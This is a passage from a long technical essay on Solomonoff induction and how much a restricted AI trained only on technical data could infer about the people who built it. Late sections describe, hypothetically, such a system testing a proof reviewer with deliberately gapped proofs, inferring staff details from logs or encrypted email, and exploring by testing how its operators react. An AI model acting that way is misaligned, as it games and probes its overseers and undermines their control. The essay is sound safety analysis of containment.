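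There is no evidence for such a generator. Schmidhuber predicted that neutron decay contains undiscovered patterns, and thought nobody had looked for them systematically. The forum post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* raises a related problem. After a million fair-looking quantum coin flips, the universal prior still assigns far more probability to a thousand heads in a row than to a typical irregular sequence of the same length. If quantum outcomes followed that prior, simple patterns should turn up more often than chance predicts, but real quantum coin flips pass all the known tests for randomness.

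Quantum noise could pass tests for randomness and still come from a deterministic generator, since the digits of pi look random too. M could settle the question with a few thousand bits of raw quantum noise, but people can't run M. The standard view, which is probably right, is that the noise is truly random. Anyone who says that chance prevents an ideal reasoner from computing facts about humans is relying on that view.

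### Facts that many species share

If chance is real, the number of bits needed to specify a fact about humans depends on how many possible species it applies to. Some facts probably hold for nearly every species that could write a physics textbook. *Counting on Beauty* (2008), a paper about messages to extraterrestrials, reports the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's argument that all intelligent problem-solvers have limited space, time and resources, and that each species will eventually come across certain ideas that are much simpler than others with similar uses. Counting is presumably one of them. M could be confident that whoever wrote its data can count, remember and manipulate objects, and these facts would take almost no bits to specify.

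Biologists disagree about how far this extends to bodies. Stephen Jay Gould held that chance dominates evolution. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again even in a million replays of life's history, as *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* recounts. If the chance is below one in a million per replay, specifying the accidents that led to us takes at least 20 bits. Simon Conway Morris argued that evolution repeats itself because the problems of living on Earth have a limited number of solutions. A recent study of fishes, *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, describes much evidence for both views.

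Both views could be right at different levels of detail. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argues that individual mutations are unpredictable but their larger results often recur, sometimes through independent mutations in the same genes. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) notes that eyes evolved separately about 40 times. Fish, squid, dolphins and penguins all evolved a similar streamlined shape. The paper maintains that general intelligence is not a fluke, though it accepts that *Homo sapiens* may be one.

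*Paleontological Tests* (2007) disputes such inferences. Dolphins and humans both have large brains for their size, but they also share some 3.5 billion years of ancestry and many genetic switches. Extraterrestrials would share neither with us, so parallels between animals on Earth are weak evidence about them. If this is right, many traits that seem to take few bits to specify take few only after a program has specified the early accidents of life on Earth.

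But M doesn't have to assume that intelligence is common. It can tell from its data that somebody wrote them, so it can ignore every planet without technology. How much it can then infer about the authors depends on how much technological species differ from each other. If nearly all of them have eyes, M can infer that the authors have eyes, even if only one planet in a trillion has a technological species.

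*Permanence*, a paper on why we see no sign of other civilizations, warns against assuming that all intelligent species eat pizza, but says that an incredibly advanced alien biologist could in principle infer that humans do from a detailed enough understanding of the Earth's physical and chemical environment. If chance shaped our history, those details would have to include the results of chance, such as fields of wheat, and not just the chemistry of the early Earth.

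### How technical data narrow the search

Technical data can supply part of the address, because engineering tables contain many quantities that are specific to the Earth. The charge of the electron doesn't help, since it is the same everywhere, but designs for clocks, aircraft and satellites would reveal the length of the Earth's day and year, its size and surface gravity, and its air pressure. If each of these quantities, to the precision given, ruled out all but one planet in 1,000, it would supply about 10 bits. Eight independent quantities of this kind would supply about 80 bits, slightly more than the 78 needed to pick out the Earth in Hutter's calculation.

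A reasoner could therefore find our planet in a simulated visible universe with very little data, but this wouldn't reveal much about its inhabitants. In a universe with real chance, planets with the same eight measurements could have many different histories, and the length of a planet's day is weak evidence of how many fingers its inhabitants have. The bits that distinguish between those histories have to come from clues that depend on the writers, such as their number bases, units and choice of problems.

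Suppose that 1,000 equally probable worlds fit the data, and some fact about the authors is true in only one of them. M needs about 10 more bits of evidence to raise the fact's probability to 50 percent, as with the one double-headed coin in a thousand, and nearly 17 to raise it to 99 percent. If the fact is true in 990 of the worlds, M already gives it a probability of 99 percent.

There would realistically be far more candidates. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to single out humans from all the species that might have written the data, and the data supply 900. If the remaining candidates are equally probable, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. But M would give more weight to candidates with shorter addresses. In some theories, the same rule determines which observer one should expect to be.

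M then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each question about the authors according to how common they are among the candidates. If 40 percent of the candidates by weight have ten fingers, M gives "ten" a probability of 0.4. The true answer then has a surprisal of only 1.3 bits, even though M still needs 100 more bits to identify humans. If the question is what the authors call water, the probability is spread over a vast number of possible words, so M has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

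A restricted system could therefore know something about minds in general while knowing nothing specific about people. If it couldn't tell humans from 10³⁰ other species, it would have no idea which jokes or promises work on its operators. But it could still infer that they have limited time and can't check every step of a very long proof, because that is probably true of nearly all those species.

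## What changes when computing power is finite

M could search simulated universes for the people who wrote its data only because its computing power is unlimited. A real system misses much of what its data imply, so it can gain useful knowledge by computing more, without new data. M cannot, because it has already worked out everything its data imply.

### Why nobody can compute M

M(x) is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. A computer can approximate this sum by running every program a few steps at a time, starting new programs as it goes. Whenever a program's output begins with x, the computer adds its weight to a running total. The total never falls, and it eventually gets as close to M(x) as one likes. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes such a quantity as one a computer can approximate from below. But the computer can't determine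 how close the total is, because a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print x later.

In the toy case where the data are 010101, a 10-bit program that repeats 01 and a 13-bit program that switches to 1s gave the next digit an 8/9 probability of being 0. If a 5-bit program runs for a very long time without output and then prints 0101011, that probability falls to about 3 percent, because the 5-bit program has 32 times the weight of the repeating program. M's predictions are ratios of two totals. As Young notes, such a ratio can't in general be approximated from below, so estimates of a prediction can go down as well as up.

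Solomonoff's bound implies that no program can compute M's predictions. If one could, a slightly longer program could run it and print, at every step, the digit to which M assigned the lower probability. M's predictions would then be wrong at every step. But the longer program has a finite length, so the bound allows only finitely many wrong predictions of its output, which is a contradiction.

For any program that predicts binary digits, a slightly longer program can run it and print the opposite of each guess, making every guess wrong. No real system can therefore match M's guarantee in every computable environment.

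### The cost of searching

Even a program of known length can be very hard to find. There are 2ᴷ strings of K bits, so a blind search for a K-bit program takes about 2ᴷ trials, and every ten extra bits multiply the number of trials by about 1,000. At K = 100 the search takes about 10³⁰ trials, which would last about 40,000 years at a billion billion trials a second. M makes at most 100 wrong guesses in a deterministic environment of the same complexity.

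The search also needs a time limit for each program, since some programs never finish. Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which Finzi and colleagues mention, gives higher starting weights to programs that are fast as well as short. Unlike the universal prior, it is computable.

Finzi and colleagues observed this exponential growth in computation in a trained language model. They took random rows of 32 binary cells and updated each row four times by a fixed rule. They then hid the first h cells of the starting row and trained the model to predict the final row from the rest. The model eventually predicted as well as the missing information allowed, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if it had learned to try all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells.

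Scientific problems are often easier than breaking a good cipher, because a partly correct theory makes partly correct predictions. Newton's theory of gravity was accurate enough for astronomers to notice a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's theory later explained. With a good cipher, a codebreaker can't tell when a guess is close, because a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish just as a completely wrong key does.

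### Encrypted text

Suppose a technical corpus includes an archive of the staff's emails, encrypted with a standard cipher and a 256-bit key. The corpus also includes the first 40 characters of the archive's unencrypted text, perhaps a header that the software always writes.

Forty characters are 320 bits, so a wrong key would produce exactly those characters by chance with a probability of about 2⁻³²⁰. There are about 2²⁵⁶ wrong keys, so the chance that any of them passes the test is about 2⁻⁶⁴, or one in 18 billion billion. The header therefore provides 320 bits of evidence for the right key over any particular wrong one. Of these, 256 offset the key's low initial probability, and the other 64 make it practically certain.

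M could therefore decrypt the emails, and it wouldn't need the header if the archive were long enough. Ordinary text is compressible, so as the archive grows, describing it as ordinary text encrypted with a particular key eventually takes less space than listing its digits.

If the cipher has no shortcut, as cryptographers generally believe but have not proved, a feasible reasoner can use the header only to check guesses at the key. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every key would take about 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe.

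Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Their theorem assumes that such generators exist. Suppose a generator's program is 5,000 bits long and turns a 256-bit key into a billion digits. M makes at most about 5,256 wrong guesses over the whole sequence. An efficient predictor does hardly better than chance, so it makes about 500 million.

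The ideal case greatly exaggerates what a real system could learn from encrypted data. The information about the staff is in the corpus, but no feasible system can use it without the key. If the key were truly random and as long as the archive, even M would learn nothing from the encrypted part beyond its length.

### Keeping only the best hypothesis

One way to save computation is to keep only the best hypothesis instead of weighing them all. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, adds each hypothesis's length to its total surprisal on the data so far and selects the hypothesis with the smallest sum. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* calls MDL a common substitute for a Bayesian mixture, which is often impossible to compute and takes a lot of computation even to approximate. In practice, people usually approximate the best hypothesis too, for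 example by accepting one that no small change would improve.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that the predictions of minimum description length (MDL) still converge to the true ones if the true environment is among the hypotheses. But the bound on the total squared error rises from K ln 2 to a multiple of 2ᴷ, where K is the environment's complexity in bits. For K = 100, the bound rises from about 69 to at least 10³⁰.

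An MDL predictor can learn much less from a mistake than a mixture can. If all the hypotheses are deterministic, each wrong guess by a mixture rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so the mixture makes at most K mistakes. A wrong guess by an MDL predictor may rule out only the hypothesis it was using, and as many as 2ᴷ hypotheses can have the same weight as the true one.

Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives an example with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about a source of binary digits. Under one hypothesis, the source prints 1s forever. Under each of the others, it switches permanently to 0s at a different digit, from the first to the 1,023rd. The source actually prints 1s forever. At the first step, all but one of the hypotheses predict a 1, so the mixture gives it a probability of 99.9 percent. Each of the first 1,023 digits rules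 out one more hypothesis, and the mixture's total surprisal over the whole stream is exactly ten bits.

An MDL predictor has to break a tie between 1,024 hypotheses. If it always picks the one that predicts an immediate switch, it guesses wrong 1,023 times in a row. Poland and Hutter analyse a less extreme version, in which the predictor compares the best hypothesis that predicts a 0 with the best that predicts a 1. The two hypotheses have equal weights, so the predictor gives each digit a probability of 1/2 for 1,023 steps. The squared gaps for both symbols sum to about 512.

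MDL can also be badly overconfident. Suppose an MDL predictor starts with equal probabilities for a fair coin and a source that produces only 0s. After one 0, the source of 0s is the better hypothesis, so the predictor gives a 1 no chance of coming next. If the source is the coin and the next digit is a 1, the surprisal is infinite. In the earlier example with odds of 8 to 1 for ten fingers over eight, this predictor would rule out eight fingers.

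These failures are worst cases. When the hypotheses are all coins with different biases, the total error can still be exponential in K. But Poland and Hutter show that in their example, the error shrinks steadily and is spread over an enormous number of steps, which they consider tolerable in practice.

According to Poland and Hutter, training a neural network with a penalty for complexity is roughly a search for one MDL hypothesis. Although training settles on one set of weights, the resulting network can itself act like a mixture, because its predictions within a single document may still reflect many possibilities about the text. Any guarantee about those predictions then depends on how closely the network approximates the ideal mixture.

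### Close on average, far off in rare environments

Li and Teng study this in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026). They count a predictor as within η bits of M if its total surprisal is on average at most η bits higher than M's on data streams drawn at random according to M's probabilities. For a trained network, η measures how far training has fallen short of the ideal.

They prove that in any environment of complexity K, such a predictor's total squared error is at most of the order of

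$$K + \eta\,2^{K}$$

If K is 100 and η is one millionth of a bit, the second term is about 10²⁴, while M's total in the same environment is at most about 69.

The average can be tiny despite such a large error because an environment of complexity 100 has a weight of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in M. An extra loss of 10²⁴ bits in that environment adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average.

For infinitely many environments, some predictor within η bits of M does about this badly. The proof uses the damaged predictor described earlier, which guesses at random after one improbable beginning. Li and Teng choose environments that print an irregular string and then zeros forever. M soon predicts the zeros almost perfectly, but the damaged predictor keeps giving each zero a probability of 1/2 for something like 10²⁴ digits.

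Real models are likely to have an η far larger than one millionth of a bit over an entire stream. Even with an η that small, the second term exceeds the first once an environment's complexity is more than about 25 bits. At a complexity of 100 bits, η would have to be below about 10⁻²⁸ for the second term to remain smaller than the first.

The average case is much better. If we weight every environment by its prior probability, the predictor's average squared error exceeds M's by at most 0.69η. One disastrous failure in a very improbable environment can account for all of that excess, but then the bound rules out failures elsewhere. This bound needs a separate proof because the average of the worst-case limits is infinite.

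Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can do well on broad benchmarks but badly on rare tasks. They mention a similar pattern in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Earlier studies found that distillation can improve average performance while worsening performance for underrepresented groups.

### When people are a tiny share of the training data

Li and Teng also consider families of environments, which could be chess games, patents or emails. Suppose that a family makes up a share λ of the training data. On average over the family, the model's squared error exceeds that of an ideal predictor made only for that family by at most

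$$\ln 2\left(\sqrt{\log_2\frac{1}{\lambda}}+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\lambda}}\right)^{2}$$

which is of the order of log₂(1/λ) + η/λ. The first term is the cost of recognizing the family, which even an ideal mixture has to pay. The second comes from imperfect training. Only the family's total share matters, so each member can be extremely rare.

For example, suppose every document has 1,000 tokens and training leaves the model's surprisal one bit per document above the ideal. Both figures are invented.

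| Family's share of training data | log₂(1/λ) | η/λ | Limit on extra squared error per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 10 | 17 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 840 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |

The squared error can't exceed 2 per token, or 2,000 per document, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a family with a share of one in a million. An ideal mixture would still need at most about 20 bits of extra surprisal to recognize a document from that family.

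This suggests that if a few documents about people slipped through a restricted system's filter, a network could easily fail to learn from them, because doing so would barely reduce its average loss. M would learn from every one. Suppose these documents make up one in a million, and that learning everything they teach would save 1,000 bits on each. The average loss would fall by only a thousandth of a bit per document, while training in this example already leaves a whole bit unexploited.

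The theorem only limits how badly a model can do, so a designer can't use it to prove that the model won't learn something. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from very little French text.

Such ignorance may also be easy to correct. Li and Teng analyse further training on a mixture of new and original data. If half the mixture is about people and training is as accurate as before, the limit for documents about people falls to 4, as in the first row of the table. The same limit applies to the original technical documents, so the model need not lose its other skills.

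Developers who want a model to handle rare families well can train on more examples of them. Li and Teng also suggest labelling the training data by category and minimizing the largest excess loss in any category, instead of the average. Designers of a restricted system would have to exclude documents about people from this method, because it would otherwise make those rare documents as important as everything else.

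### Learning by computation alone

DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its learning algorithm and the rules of chess both have short descriptions, so a short program with a simple source of pseudorandom numbers could reproduce the trained network, given enough time. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, even though its weights hold megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. By this measure AlphaZero has learned almost nothing, and Finzi and colleagues argue that a theory with that implication is incomplete.

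They propose a measure called epiplexity. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbf{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected surprisal. The chosen program's length is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected surprisal is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited time can find, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. A million zeros have little of either. The output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly as much time-bounded entropy as coin tosses.

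Nobody can search through all these programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much structure each network has learned. Their simpler method takes the network's surprisal at each training token, just before it learns from that token, subtracts the finished network's surprisal at the same token, and adds up the differences. On a graph of loss against training tokens, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 2.5 million bits.

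This estimate rests partly on a heuristic argument. In a more rigorous method, one network generates text and a second learns from it. The sum of the KL divergences between their predictions is approximately the number of bits needed to describe the second network. This method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long, and its estimates are usually several times smaller, but the two methods mostly agree on which data have more structure.

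Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of binary cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

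- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The models soon predicted it as well as possible, and it had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.
- Rule 30 produces rows that look random. The models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was no measurable epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder. The loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

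For M, all three rules are easy, because a short program can apply any of them 48 times.

Rule 54 creates patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways. A model without enough computing power to simulate every step can learn these patterns and what happens when they collide, although describing them takes more bits than describing the rule. Finzi and colleagues also trained some models to work out the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, these models became the better choice and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the short rule. A learner with less computing power can therefore need more knowledge than a learner with more computing power.

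### Information and access to it

None of this violates the limits on mutual information, because computation gives a learner access to information already in its data. For instance, the product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, so M gains nothing from also seeing one of them. A bounded learner that has only the product may have no feasible way to factor it, so seeing one of the primes could reduce its surprisal by about 1,000 bits.

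Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, similarly distinguish the information in a set of observations from the part that a learner can extract with a given computing budget. Conservation of information limits the total, and how much of it the learner can extract depends on its methods and computing power.

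More computing power may therefore let a restricted system work out more about people without any new data. Suppose its corpus contains a log that reveals when the staff slept, but only after a very long calculation. A weak model learns nothing about the staff from the log, while a stronger model with the same corpus might work out when they slept. Tests on the weak model would then give designers false confidence about the stronger one. An upper limit calculated from the corpus, like the two million bits in the earlier leakage budget, applies to both models.

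The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves first or the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, but when the position comes first, the model has to infer how the game might have reached it, which is harder. Models trained this way had a higher loss but learned more structure. After further training, they did about as well as the other models on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead.

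### Do trained networks approximate M?

In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate M. According to Li and Teng, they used synthetic sequences generated by programs for a universal computer, with limits on each program's length and running time. A network that predicts these sequences well enough approximates a restricted version of M. Relaxing the limits and using larger networks and more data should in principle bring it closer to M. Genewein and colleagues (2026) related this approach to data compression. They also stressed that its theory assumed perfect training, a gap that Li and Teng's theorems begin to fill.

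Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models approximate M too. Young and Witbrock (2025) modelled them as bounded approximations of M. Wan and Mei (2025) made the stronger claim that standard training approximates the universal prior. Zenil and colleagues object that training a model to predict text fits it to whatever distribution the text has, and that nothing in this objective gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. They add that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the model's prior is already close to the universal one. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about whether that assumption is true.

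Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on predicting sequences of digits from a class of about 178,000 programs. They compared the models with a simple method that estimates each digit's probability from how often it has appeared so far. If a mixture gives this method a weight of 0.1, its total surprisal can exceed the method's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple method, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the 3.32-bit limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind. A mixture would level off in the same range if it gave the simple method a weight between about 1 in 130 and 1 in 8,000.

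This is good evidence that most of these models are far from M on such sequences. However, the models also assigned some probability to continuations that the programs never produce, such as symbols other than digits. The test penalizes this, but it is reasonable for a model of ordinary text, where a run of digits usually ends. The test also included no frontier systems. Zenil and colleagues consider systems such as Fable and Astra better candidates because, in their view, these also construct explicit programs and models.

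Young now objects instead that M predicts a single stream and has no counterpart to training on a dataset. Joining the documents into one stream adds information that the dataset may not contain, such as their order. Young's hierarchical version starts with a weighted collection of universal priors, one for each possible reference machine. Each document then shifts the weight towards the priors that predicted it well. Young proves that this is still a form of Solomonoff induction, and that its excess error is at most about the complexity of the process that generates the documents. The hierarchical version is an ideal model of training and, like M, cannot be computed.

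A restricted system may differ from M mainly in where its prior comes from. M gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the people who wrote its data before it receives any. A network's prior comes from its design and training, so a network trained only on technical documents may give almost no weight to any hypothesis about people. It could process thousands of tables in base ten without connecting the base to fingers. But a network that has learned to invent and test hypotheses in physics might be able to do the same for the people who wrote its data.

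## What the theorem assumes: a language, a passive observer and a computable world

M's prior depends on its reference machine, the programming language that fixes the length of every hypothesis. Solomonoff's theorem holds for any universal language. Over a long stream, the choice of language usually makes little difference to M's total error, but it can largely determine what M believes about people.

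### A language with an encyclopaedia built in

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. For any two universal languages U and V, and for every object x,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV}$$

where c_UV is the length of a translator, a program that lets U run programs written for V. The constant is the same for every x, but it can be enormous, and it can be very different in the two directions.

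Suppose the shortest program for some encyclopaedia is 100 million bits long in an ordinary language. Now define a new language that adds one digit to the start of each program. The rest runs as an ordinary program, but if the first digit is 1, it can also read the encyclopaedia. In the new language, printing the encyclopaedia takes only a few bits, and specifying a single fact in it takes about 30, enough to give a position among a billion characters. No description is more than one bit longer than in the ordinary language. Translating from the new language to the ordinary one takes 100 million bits, because the translator has to contain the whole encyclopaedia.

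A version of M that uses the new language would start out with an encyclopaedia's worth of human facts. It would still assign any data at least half the probability that the ordinary version does, so its surprisal on a technical corpus would be at most one bit higher. An auditor who measured only its technical predictions could easily miss the difference.

A perverse language can do the opposite. In the earlier example of two environments that differ only after the trillionth digit, M favored ten fingers over eight by 8 to 1. A language could change the answer to "eight" in every program's output unless the program starts with a million 1s. It would still be universal, because any ordinary program runs correctly after that prefix. M's technical predictions would be as good as before, but the answer "ten" would have a surprisal of about a million bits.

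Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a universal language may have no programs shorter than some length m. For such a language, the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors on any sequence, even one of all zeros. One way to exclude these languages is to require short translators to and from a trusted reference language, but someone still has to choose the reference. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by modeling random jumps between languages, with shorter translators making a jump more likely. He looked for a distribution over languages that these jumps would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

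### Whether the choice washes out

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that the choice eventually stops mattering. With probability one, the predictions of any two versions of M converge as the data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter add that a predictor can start with a large body of background knowledge, perhaps all of science, so it has already seen a long stream of data when a new question comes up.

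This reply is convincing for physics but much weaker for facts about humans. Data can correct a prior only if the competing hypotheses predict different data. In the example with fingers, a trillion digits of technical data leave the odds set by the language unchanged. The designers of a restricted system withhold the background knowledge that would correct those odds.

According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), it also matters whether we choose the languages or the sequence first. If we fix two languages and then let a sequence grow, its complexities per digit in the two languages converge. But once the sequence is fixed, we can choose two languages that make its complexities differ by as much as we like. A record of human facts is a fixed sequence, so long-run convergence doesn't limit how much its complexity can vary between languages.

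*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a smaller example, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language with different basic operations, the second program could be shorter, and M would then assign a higher probability to a one. Neth argues that the theory itself gives no reason to prefer Python.

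The dilemma in Neth's title arises because defenders answer two objections separately. They answer the objection about the choice of language by saying that predictors using different languages converge, and the objection that M is incomputable by saying that real systems can approximate it. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, such as the one that makes all its guesses wrong. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will converge. A theorem by Nielsen and Stewart implies that such predictors may even move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

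A defender could say that the approximations are only tools for estimating M's probabilities, which are the ones that matter. Neth replies that a physical system can probably only hold and act on a computable prior, so it can't really adopt M's. I find this persuasive, but it shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed, not that real systems usually disagree.

Sterkenburg goes further, arguing that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal language and resource limits. So even if a network approximates M, we can't infer from that what it will predict about people. Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports a preference for simplicity. The proof that M is reliable relies on every computable environment having some weight, but it doesn't require simpler environments to have more. On this view, researchers should instead study the particular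 biases of each real method.

Young's hierarchical version of the theory, in which training documents shift the weights of reference machines, should help with the subjects those documents cover. But technical documents can't change the relative weights of two machines that differ only in their predictions about humans, and someone still has to choose the initial weights.

### What people build in before training

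A real system has no reference machine in the strict sense, but its design plays a similar role. People chose its architecture, data format and hardware, so the design may carry information about them before the system receives any data. Neth notes that even M's predictions depend on how someone encodes a real problem as binary digits.

Data formats can carry a lot of information about people. Even the ASCII character code, from the 1960s, includes a character that rings a bell to get an operator's attention. Language models usually read text as tokens, from a fixed list that developers compile from ordinary writing. Common words often have their own entries, so the list reveals which words people use most. If a list of 100,000 tokens compresses to two million bits, it could contain as much information about people as the whole corpus in the earlier leakage budget.

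Architectures probably contain less information about people. Engineers developed the transformer to translate between human languages, and the details that made it good at this may favour patterns found in human speech. But Levin's conservation law limits the total. If a training program compresses to 100,000 bits and starts the network from random numbers, the program and the untrained network together contain at most about 100,000 bits about people, except by improbable luck. Designers could reduce this information by training on raw binary data instead of tokens. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary text would add far more, because it is close to using the language with the built-in encyclopaedia.

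### Why nobody can state the bound for humans

Even if everyone agreed on a language, nobody could calculate K(μ) for an environment that includes people. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program, perhaps only 10,000 bits long, could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a million bits can print that string.

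Compression can give an upper limit on a file's complexity. If the compressed file and the program that unpacks it total a billion bits, the complexity is at most about a billion bits. The true value may be far lower. For example, a standard compressor would need about a million bits to store the first million binary digits of pi, even though a short program can generate them.

An upper limit on K(μ) is still useful for showing that M will learn quickly, because it limits M's errors, though perhaps very loosely. Designers who want M to stay ignorant would have to show that the human facts have high complexity even given the corpus, and failing to compress them doesn't show this. The figure of 900,000 missing bits in the earlier example was invented, and nobody could verify such a figure for a real corpus.

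For coin flips, a counting argument makes up for this, because almost all records of a million flips have a complexity close to a million bits. Facts about humans are not random draws from a known distribution, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

Compressors can at least give rough estimates of how much two bodies of data have in common. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a measure that takes the number of bits needed to turn one object into the other, using the direction that needs more bits, and divides it by the complexity of the more complex object. The result is near 0 for almost identical objects and near 1 for unrelated ones. Researchers replaced K with the length of ordinary compressors' output and reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA, and a family tree of more than 50 languages.

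Designers could try the same method on a technical corpus and a collection of writing about people. A score well below 1 would be a warning, but a score near 1 would be much weaker evidence that the corpus is safe, because a compressor misses connections that take a lot of computation to find. For example, it would find no connection in an archive of encrypted emails, even though M could decrypt them.

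### Single moments and single runs

The theorem limits M's total error, so we can't use it to determine how well M will answer a question about humans at a particular time. Simpler predictors can have better guarantees about their error at a given time. Chernov and colleagues note that if every observation is an independent draw from one distribution, as with repeated coin tosses, the error after n observations is typically proportional to 1/√n. But M has to allow for every computable environment, including those that change abruptly.

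There is a limit for single predictions in deterministic environments, but it is rarely useful. Rathmanner and Hutter state it as

$$2^{-K(n)} \le 1 - M(x_n|x_1\ldots x_{n-1}) \le C\,2^{-K(n)}$$

up to constant factors. The middle term is the probability that M fails to give to the correct nth symbol, and C depends on the complexity of the environment. If C were 2¹⁰⁰, the upper limit would be above 1, and therefore meaningless, until K(n) exceeded 100 bits. No number below about 10²⁶ is that complex, so the limit would guarantee nothing for the first 10²⁶ symbols.

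The limit on squared error is also an average over the data that the environment might produce, but people have only one history. M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, which still allows exceptions. Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that, for some versions of M, the exceptions include some sequences that pass every computable test for randomness, as well as ones that look untypical, such as a fair coin that keeps landing heads. On those random-looking sequences, M's probabilities oscillate around the true ones forever.

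This doesn't contradict the limit on extra surprisal, because gains and losses can cancel. If M gives heads a probability of 60 percent on a fair toss and the coin lands heads, M has 0.26 bits less surprisal than a predictor that knows the coin is fair. If M later gives only 42 percent to an outcome that occurs, it has about 0.25 bits more. The two predictors' totals are then almost equal, although M's probabilities were wrong both times. Such sequences have a combined probability of zero, so I doubt they matter for learning about humans.

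### A system that can act

The theorem describes a passive observer that sees each symbol regardless of what it predicted. Many real systems instead produce outputs and get replies to them, and these replies can be much less or much more informative than ordinary data.

A system that is told only whether each guess is right may need up to about 2ᴷ guesses to find a fact with K missing bits. For the engineer's minute of birth in the earlier example, that is about a million guesses. The first reply carries only about 0.00002 bits on average, because it is almost certain to be "wrong".

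The theorem still holds, because it limits errors in predicting the replies. A system that predicts "wrong" each time is nearly always correct, and its total surprisal on the replies is 20 bits whether it finds the right minute early or late. It can therefore predict the replies almost perfectly while guessing the wrong minute hundreds of thousands of times.

A system that can choose its questions learns far faster. If it can ask whether the birth was in the first half of the remaining period, each reply carries one bit, and 20 questions are enough.

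Even a system that only proves theorems might find ways to do this. Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects each proof. The system could test how large a gap the reviewer will overlook by submitting a proof with a medium-sized gap, then trying a larger or smaller one depending on the reply. If the reviewer is consistent, ten submissions could locate the limit to within one part in 1,000. An upper limit on leaks from the training corpus doesn't include these replies, so designers would have to add up to one bit for each.

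Acting also makes the choice of language more dangerous. Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that uses a universal prior to predict the rewards of each possible course of action and chooses the best. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior for it, which puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy but never rewards it again once it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so no evidence can lower its weight.

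With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can keep obeying as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. The translator that runs ordinary programs in this language is only seven bits long. Using this language would add at most seven bits to a passive predictor's surprisal, but AIXI might follow a bad policy forever. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI predicts only a third of binary digits correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. In this task, the problem disappears if AIXI cares only about its next reward.

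AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. An agent that never asks questions about people could therefore remain ignorant of the answers, however well it reasons. Adding deliberate exploration makes the agent's choices close to optimal on average in the long run, whatever the language. Leike and Hutter warn that the agent then has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. In a restricted system, such exploration would probably include testing how its operators react.

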